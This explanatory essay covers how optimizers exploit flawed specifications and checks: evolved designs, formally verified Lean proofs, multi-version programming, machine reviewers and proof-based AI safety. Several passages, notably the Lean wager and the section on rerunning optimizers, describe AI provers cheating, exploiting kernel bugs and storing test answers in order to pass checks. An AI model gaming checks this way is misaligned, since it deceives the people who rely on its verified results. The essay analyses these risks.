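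Researchers also often fail to report the flaws they find. They fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish the second result. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, most such stories spread only by word of mouth, because researchers tend to see them as a distraction and surprise is hard to express in the language of a scientific paper. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes, 16 of which had not been documented before. Some of the flaws were very old when they were found. An evolutionary algorithm playing the arcade game Q*bert found a bug that let it score almost a million points, compared with a previous record of about 24,000. The game's original developers had not known about the bug, although people had been playing the game for decades.

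Collections of striking stories also leave out dull flaws, such as a wrong constant that changed a result by 3%. They favour flaws that somebody diagnosed, because an anecdote needs an ending. One exception, in the newer collection, is a program that made a simulated robot's task easier or harder. It seemed to recognize which of two agents it was dealing with and to help one of them, and the researchers never fully worked out how. People also tell these stories years later, when the steps may seem more orderly than they were, and retelling can change the details, as it did with Thompson's circuit.

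A better way to estimate what people miss is to closely examine randomly chosen solutions or specifications, whether or not anything looks wrong. The check of 100 random statements from the Formal Conjectures collection found faults that AI provers were unlikely to expose. Few other fields have similar checks. Even in a random check, reviewers count only the flaws they can recognize.

### Strange solutions to sound problems

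An odd result can also be a false alarm. Babak Hodjat tested a computing platform on a standard problem in which a program must learn to pass on the right one of several input signals. The search returned a program that seemed to have too few rules to do this, and the team assumed that it had exploited a bug in the scoring. But when they ran it on every possible input, it was right every time. The program relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules, so it needed fewer of them.

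In late 2013, the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues in Vienna spent weeks trying to design an experiment that would entangle three photons in a particular way, so that measurements on the separate photons would give linked results. Krenn wrote MELVIN, a program that combines lasers, crystals, beam splitters and other standard parts at random and calculates what each arrangement does. Within hours it found a design that three experimentalists and a theorist had failed to find in months. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015) describes MELVIN's designs as relying on "highly unfamiliar, but perfectly conceivable" techniques.

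In early 2016, one of MELVIN's solutions made no sense to him. His first thought, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, was "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist". He had given MELVIN two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, meaning that each photon has three possible states. He expected combining the pairs to give at most $3\times3=9$ dimensions, but this solution had far more.

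The explanation lay in an effect that physicists had demonstrated in the early 1990s. Suppose two crystals can each produce a pair of photons, and the paths from both overlap so perfectly that nobody can tell which crystal a pair came from. Quantum theory then adds the two possibilities like waves. If each crystal alone produces 1,000 pairs a second, the two together produce

$$R = 1000\,\bigl|1+e^{i\varphi}\bigr|^2 = 2000\,(1+\cos\varphi)$$

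pairs a second, where $\varphi$ depends on the difference in path length. The rate can be anything from 0 to 4,000. MELVIN had put its two crystals inside an interferometer, a device that splits light and recombines it, and this made them equivalent to a larger number of crystals with overlapping paths. Krenn's limit of nine assumed that there were only two sources. The specification was sound and his expectation was wrong.

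Once he understood the trick, he could immediately apply it to other problems. A Chinese team working with him later built a version with four photon-pair sources on a single chip and collected data for more than 16 hours. In *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020), Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger report that several computer-made designs have worked in laboratories and that some led to new scientific concepts.

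Understanding one of MELVIN's designs took days or weeks. Its successor, THESEUS, represents an experiment as a network of points and lines, and removes lines until removing any more would destroy the desired result. Krenn's group can understand most of these designs almost at once. But when his student Sören Arlt used a later program to look for a way to entangle two photons that had never met, its design looked nothing like the standard method from 1993. Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. A separate mathematical analysis showed that the design was right, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment and confirmed that it worked.

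These problems were unusually well posed because the target state has an exact mathematical definition, the theory of the components is very reliable, and researchers can test the answer in a laboratory. Krenn's work on gravitational-wave detectors is a harder case. These detectors use lasers to measure tiny changes in the length of arms several kilometres long. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, report 50 designs that beat the planned Voyager detector in simulation, even after an optimizer had tuned Voyager for the same frequencies. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

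Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that if his students had shown him such a design, he would have called it ridiculous. His team took months to work out what one design did. It sent the light round an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it, probably using a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had proposed decades earlier and nobody had tried. The paper explains simplified versions of three of the designs in some detail. One simplified version was only half as sensitive as the original, so the explanation does not fully account for the original's sensitivity.

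Krenn is less satisfied with these explanations than the paper suggests. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) write that after half a year of analysis, the team still lacked an overall understanding of the detectors. The team could calculate how the detectors would perform, by hand or with independent software, but could not explain why they worked. Krenn and Champion use a demanding standard from the philosopher Henk de Regt, under which people understand something when they can predict its main features without an exact calculation. The team may well have identified the tricks in three designs without meeting that standard.

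The detector project also had real flaws in its specification. The score measured sensitivity at 100 frequencies. With fewer, the program produced detectors with extremely narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at the tested frequencies, much as Drela's program had added a bump for each lift coefficient. The score also left out the thermal noise of the mirror coatings. When the team later calculated this noise for the simplified designs, they found it unacceptably high where the light bounced between mirrors very close together. The search had allowed distances as short as 10 centimetres, at which the light falls on a small spot and the noise is worse. The team raised the minimum to 5 metres and optimized the designs again. A physicist could have calculated the noise, and so found this flaw, without understanding the designs.

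So the same project produced strange designs that were legitimate and others that exposed a flaw, and nobody could tell them apart by how strange they looked. A rough calculation shows how much weight strangeness deserves. Suppose one problem in five is misposed, and that 90% of misposed problems and 30% of sound ones lead to strange solutions. The probability that a strange solution comes from a misposed problem is then

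$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.3}\approx 0.43 .$$

Seeing a strange solution roughly doubles the probability that the problem is flawed, but a sound problem is still more likely. With a powerful optimizer and a large search space, sound problems probably produce strange solutions more often than this estimate assumes, which makes strangeness even weaker evidence. The detectors have so far worked only in calculations, so another omission in the simulation could still be found.

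### A wager on Lean proofs

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on how long a flaw in a Lean proof can go unnoticed by experts who examine it. One has about eight years of experience with formal methods, though not mainly with Lean. The other writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. The loser will pay the money to a charity the winner chooses.

The first will win if, within a year, somebody publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that meets several conditions. The proof must attract discussion among Lean users, for example by claiming a significant result, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time on it. It must pass Comparator, the tool that rechecks a proof against a trusted statement. The experts must also need at least 48 hours to find the flaw, which can be a subtle error in the specification or a bug in Lean itself.

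Both bettors expect more soundness bugs and expect AI systems to exploit them. The first argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, because a computer can check the results, and that such training consistently produces models that cheat. As the models improve, this bettor expects some of the cheating to get past human readers too. The bettor is also wary of any guarantee because of experience in computer security, where attackers have exploited even the physics of memory chips and people struggle to spot malicious code by reading it.

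The second bettor thinks that a false proof will be hard to hide once experts start looking for the trick. Lean lets them examine a proof in many ways, and an exploit that gets past one check tends to fail another. The faulty definition in the Collatz "disproof", for instance, got past the kernel but fails as ordinary Lean code. The commands needed to cheat are also distinctive, so reviewers can search for them. Whatever a program does while Lean is compiling it, the proof it produces is a file of plain expressions, which experts can inspect without running the program's code. The bettor is less sure about misformalized statements and admits to having said little about them.

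The bet's terms favour quick detection in one respect, because a surprising claim about a famous problem makes experts suspicious from the start. A proof of a minor lemma deep inside a large project would get much less scrutiny. The bet also counts only flaws that somebody finds, so the second bettor would win if nobody found the flaw in a false proof within the year.

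## Whether more checks can replace understanding

The wager is about what experts can find by reading a proof. Reading takes time, and one alternative is to run more checks on solutions instead. How well this works depends on what the extra checks test.

Let $S$ be the set of solutions that meet the specification and $I$ the set of solutions that meet the intent. If a problem is misposed, $S$ can contain solutions that are not in $I$. A perfect checker for the specification accepts everything in $S$, including these flawed solutions, so its verdict can't help anyone tell them from the good ones. Someone who thinks that one in five solutions in $S$ is flawed should still give a solution a one-in-five chance of being flawed after a hundred perfect checkers have accepted it.

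Real checkers have bugs, so a second checker for the same specification can catch a solution outside $S$ that the first one missed. A check can catch a solution that is in $S$ but not in $I$ only if it adds something the specification lacks. Vacuity detection does this in a small way, because it tests whether a request ever occurs, which the formula doesn't require.

### Programs that fail together

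If two checkers each miss 1% of flaws and their misses are independent, only 0.01% of flaws get past both. Engineers rely on this arithmetic for physical parts, because two bolts rarely wear out at the same time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the arithmetic doesn't automatically apply to design mistakes.

The trouble is that some flaws are harder to spot than others. Let $m$ be the probability that a checker misses a given flaw. If two checkers of the same kind work separately, the share of flaws that both miss is

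$$\mathbb{E}[m^2] = (\mathbb{E}[m])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m).$$

If two checkers work independently and each misses 1% of flaws, together they miss 0.01% only if every flaw is equally hard to spot. If each instead misses half of the hardest 2% of flaws and catches all the others, each still misses 1% overall, but together they miss 0.5%, which is fifty times as many. If both miss the same 1%, the second checker adds nothing.

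In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an imaginary missile defence system. Each program had to examine up to 100 radar points, evaluate 15 mostly geometric conditions and determine whether to launch an interceptor.

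The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. Eight programs failed at once in two cases. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities.

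Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes in geometry. A program can decide whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these possibilities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the cosine of a thousandth of a radian is only half a millionth less than 1, so a comparison of limited precision can treat the angle as zero.

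Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had cleaned up after an earlier experiment. A wrong launch condition in the specification would have been worse for anyone relying on a vote, because all 28 programs could have agreed on the wrong answer.

AI systems now make it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents from five families, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 tests.

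| | Students' programs | AI agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million cases | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Cases with two or more failures, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Cases with two or more failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |

To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is far too big when the points form a long, flat triangle. Programs from different companies and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification, but by their own analysis the circle error is a mistake in geometry.

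Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, since the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. If failures had been independent, the groups would have averaged about 0.3.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required reliability is very high, engineers can't measure how independent their programs are and correct for any dependence. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. Engineers could test each program for a shorter time and multiply the failure rates, but this assumes that the programs fail independently, which is what needs to be tested.

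Separately written proof checkers protect Lean users against some faults. Lean's release notes describe kernel bugs that get past Comparator unless the user also runs an outside checker such as nanoda. Accidental errors seldom trigger unrelated bugs in two checkers at once, but the "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture triggered such a pair. A search that rewards getting past both checkers will favour such pairs of bugs, however unlikely they are to arise by chance.

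### An evolved antenna in orbit

Testing the finished object reveals facts that both the specification and the simulator left out. NASA relied on such tests for an antenna on its Space Technology 5 satellites.

Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved the antenna in simulation. It had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit into a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide, and send a signal at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions, at every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis. It also had to reflect less than about 1% of the transmitter's power back. Each candidate was a short list of instructions such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". The score multiplied penalties for reflected power, weak signals and the number of directions in which the signal fell below the minimum. To simplify the calculation, the simulations replaced the satellite's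 body with an idealized flat surface (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003, *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*).

*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the first antenna, which had four identical branching arms, met the requirements, but they changed while it was being tested for flight. The satellites would now fly in a much lower orbit, so they also needed a signal within 40 degrees of the axis. The team switched to a single arm and changed the score. They also banned branches because they had found branching antennas hard to build precisely enough, a problem the original score had not covered.

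Within a month the team had a new prototype, a crookedly bent wire that an expert would have been unlikely to draw. Measurements at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes, confirmed that it met the requirements. The team also tested pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the two-antenna satellite. Two conventional antennas from a contractor were 38% efficient together, one conventional and one evolved antenna were 80% efficient, and two evolved antennas were 93% efficient. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006 with the evolved antenna on board.

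Engineers didn't have to explain each bend in the antenna's wire, because they could measure almost everything they wanted from it. They knew the two frequencies it would use and the directions that mattered. Its signal strength also changes fairly gradually with direction. At a wavelength of about 3.5 cm, an antenna no wider than 15 cm can't shape its beam much more finely than about 14 degrees, so measurements every few degrees are unlikely to miss a serious gap. The wire is passive, with no memory or feedback that could make it behave differently next week. Thompson's tone detector had both, and nobody knows what physical effect its memory relies on.

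Trials are much less informative when the conditions are open-ended. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but the confidence in that conclusion is only about 63%, and reaching 95% would take three million such miles. They add that the result may not last, since other drivers might behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. For some products, such as a synthesized virus, a failed trial would itself be the harm that people want to prevent.

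### Machine reviewers

A reviewer that reads a solution can flag something that no formal check covers. A language model would probably flag a diet with 200 bouillon cubes, because it was trained on text written by people who know about salt. Such a reviewer understands the solution at least in part, but the people who rely on the solution need a reason to trust the reviewer.

Recent models have found errors that experts had overlooked. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in the kernel with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a release note from Lean (2026). The bug was useful only to programs that already had cruder ways to cheat. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another error, which GPT-5.6 found while the security company was testing the model for code review. The error was in a function that extracts part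 of a text. For an astronomically large starting position, the function's definition in Lean gives an empty text, while the compiled program returns the whole text. Anyone who accepts both results can derive a contradiction, and from that prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

In both cases, people could confirm the finding without trusting the model, because a proof of something false is easy to demonstrate. They can't confirm a report of "no problems found" in the same way. Suppose that 20% of solutions are flawed, and that a reviewer catches 85% of the flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of a flaw drops to

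$$\frac{0.2\times0.15}{0.2\times0.15+0.8}\approx 3.6\% .$$

A second reviewer with independent blind spots would reduce this to about 0.6%, but one with the same blind spots would leave it at 3.6%. The agents that all calculated the wrong circle suggest that models from different companies often have more blind spots in common than one would like. However, Ron and colleagues only tested writing programs, which is a different task from reviewing them.

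Reviewers can also read the specification before any solution exists. In January 2026, members of the Lean community looked at a formal statement about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2026). One reader noticed that nothing restricted the region in which a solution had to hold, so anyone could choose an empty region and "solve" the problem. The reader could see this without a proof to examine, but needed to know what the equations are for.

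### When the optimizer runs again

After a new check exposes a flaw, people usually rerun the optimizer until a solution passes. This makes the check part of the specification. If $T$ is the set of solutions that the check accepts, the optimizer now searches for the best solution in $S\cap T$, and any flawed solution it returns will be one that the check misses.

Suppose that a check catches 90% of flawed solutions and that an optimizer produces only flawed ones, each with a different flaw. Each has a 10% chance of passing. If the optimizer tries again after every rejection, the chance that a flawed solution passes within ten attempts is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, and within 44 attempts it is 99%. Someone who sees only the solution that passed can't tell how many attempts came before it.

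The damage also depends on how much the optimizer learns from each rejection. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 randomly drawn test cases. If the optimizer learns only that a program failed, and stops at the first pass, the chance that any of ten such programs passes is at most 1 in 2,300. If it also receives the cases and their correct answers, it can store all 1,000 answers in a table and be certain to pass.

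Testing each attempt on new cases keeps a program from passing with a table of stored answers, but it only helps with flaws that the cases can reveal. Hiding the check from the program is also not enough if engineers see the results and adjust the score after each failure, because their adjustments pass information about the check to the optimizer.

Building a check into the specification is often sensible, since it shrinks $S$ and may remove every flawed solution the optimizer could have found. But passing that check is then no longer independent evidence. A team with several good tests can build most of them into the score and save one for the end, such as a second simulator kept out of the search. The antenna's designers did something similar. They used only simulated results in the evolutionary search and measured only a few finished antennas in the chamber.

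### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers think people could safely use AI outputs without understanding them if those outputs came with proofs. In the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, the guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". People need not understand the proof either, as long as they understand the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper with Dalrymple, described how an untrusted AI system would supply a design together with a proof, and a trusted system would check the proof with little computation before anybody used the design.

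The scheme still requires people to understand a good deal about the problem, instead of the solution. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model, ideally one that people can interpret, and at the middle level of their scale for such models, human experts audit the whole model. They also require a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that pushing a score higher brings no further benefit. This weakens the pressure towards extreme solutions, but a solution can still be in $S$ and not in $I$.

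A proof can account for errors in the world model if people know how large those errors are. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 100,000.

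Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build good enough models for the dangers that matter most. A proof is about symbols, and somebody has to establish that the symbols match the world. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was at the limit of what researchers could do. Even a perfect proof about a DNA synthesizer would not show that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes. He also notes that engineers used formal methods to verify the Perseverance Mars lander's software but had no proof that the lander would land safely.

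One reader fairly objected that Dickson was attacking a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed narrower guarantees, such as synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Proving that a synthesizer blocks every sequence on a list doesn't require simulating bodies. But the synthesizer may still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, so the narrower guarantee is feasible because it covers only part of the intent.

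Another commenter argued that programmers can hope to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that it always does what its own specification prescribes. It is much harder to prove that the program will never harm anything else, for instance by triggering an unknown bug in somebody's server, because the proof would need a description of everything that could go wrong elsewhere. Omohundro answered that people should design infrastructure whose safety can be proved, starting with the hardware that AI runs on. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

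Dalrymple and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism by arguing that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. None of the objections above rebuts this argument.

 

Recent work has moved towards models that machines learn from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can analyse formally and whose errors people can measure. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make such a model safe to act on, because errors can enter at many other stages, from observation to planning.

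Other researchers would rather have solutions that people can read. The top level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers is a proof short enough for humans to read, understand and check, although they consider the level below sufficient for formal proofs. Reading adds more for a design than for a proof, because a reader may spot a part that does something nobody wanted, as the physicists did with the tokamak's coils. In evolved electronics, engineers can restrict the search to conventional layouts, which are easier to analyse, but the best design may lie outside them.

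### When a check is enough

For some problems, nobody needs to understand how a solution was found. Suppose we want to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers, and a computer returns 83 and 97. Multiplying them confirms the answer, even if the computer was guessing or its program was full of bugs. This check is enough because the problem statement contains everything we want, the multiplication tests all of it, and the product doesn't change with circumstances. The word "smaller" is necessary, because without it 1 times 8,051 would also pass.

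Checks come close to replacing understanding for a machine-checked proof of a short statement about whole numbers, as long as people have read the statement and the checker is sound. They also come fairly close for the antenna. They don't for a diet, because nobody can list everything a body needs, or for a program that acts on its own in the world. The purpose matters too. A proof that nobody follows can satisfy a mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true, but not one who hoped to learn a new method.

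### The limits of understanding

Understanding is also an unreliable check. Knight and Leveson asked the students how reliable their own programs were, and 21 gave estimates, ranging from 75% to 100%. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, so some students had badly misjudged code they had just written. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

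A check can sometimes make up for an author's uncertain understanding. The mathematician Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 on the proof of one theorem and still had "some small lingering doubts". In 2020 he challenged others to verify the proof by computer. According to a talk by Lean's developers, a team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections, and without fully understanding it.

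Understanding also takes time. Explaining one of the gravitational-wave detectors took months, and an optimizer can produce new designs much faster. But understanding can have benefits on a larger scale. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

A partial explanation often takes much less work than a full one, as Thompson and Layzell found when they showed that errors in their circuit's logic could not build up. The antenna's designers also needed only a partial explanation when the orbit changed. In an antenna with four identical arms, the signals from opposite arms cancel along the axis, where the satellites now needed coverage. A measurement could have shown that the existing antenna failed there, but the symmetry implied that every other antenna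 of this kind would fail too, however long the designers ran the search.
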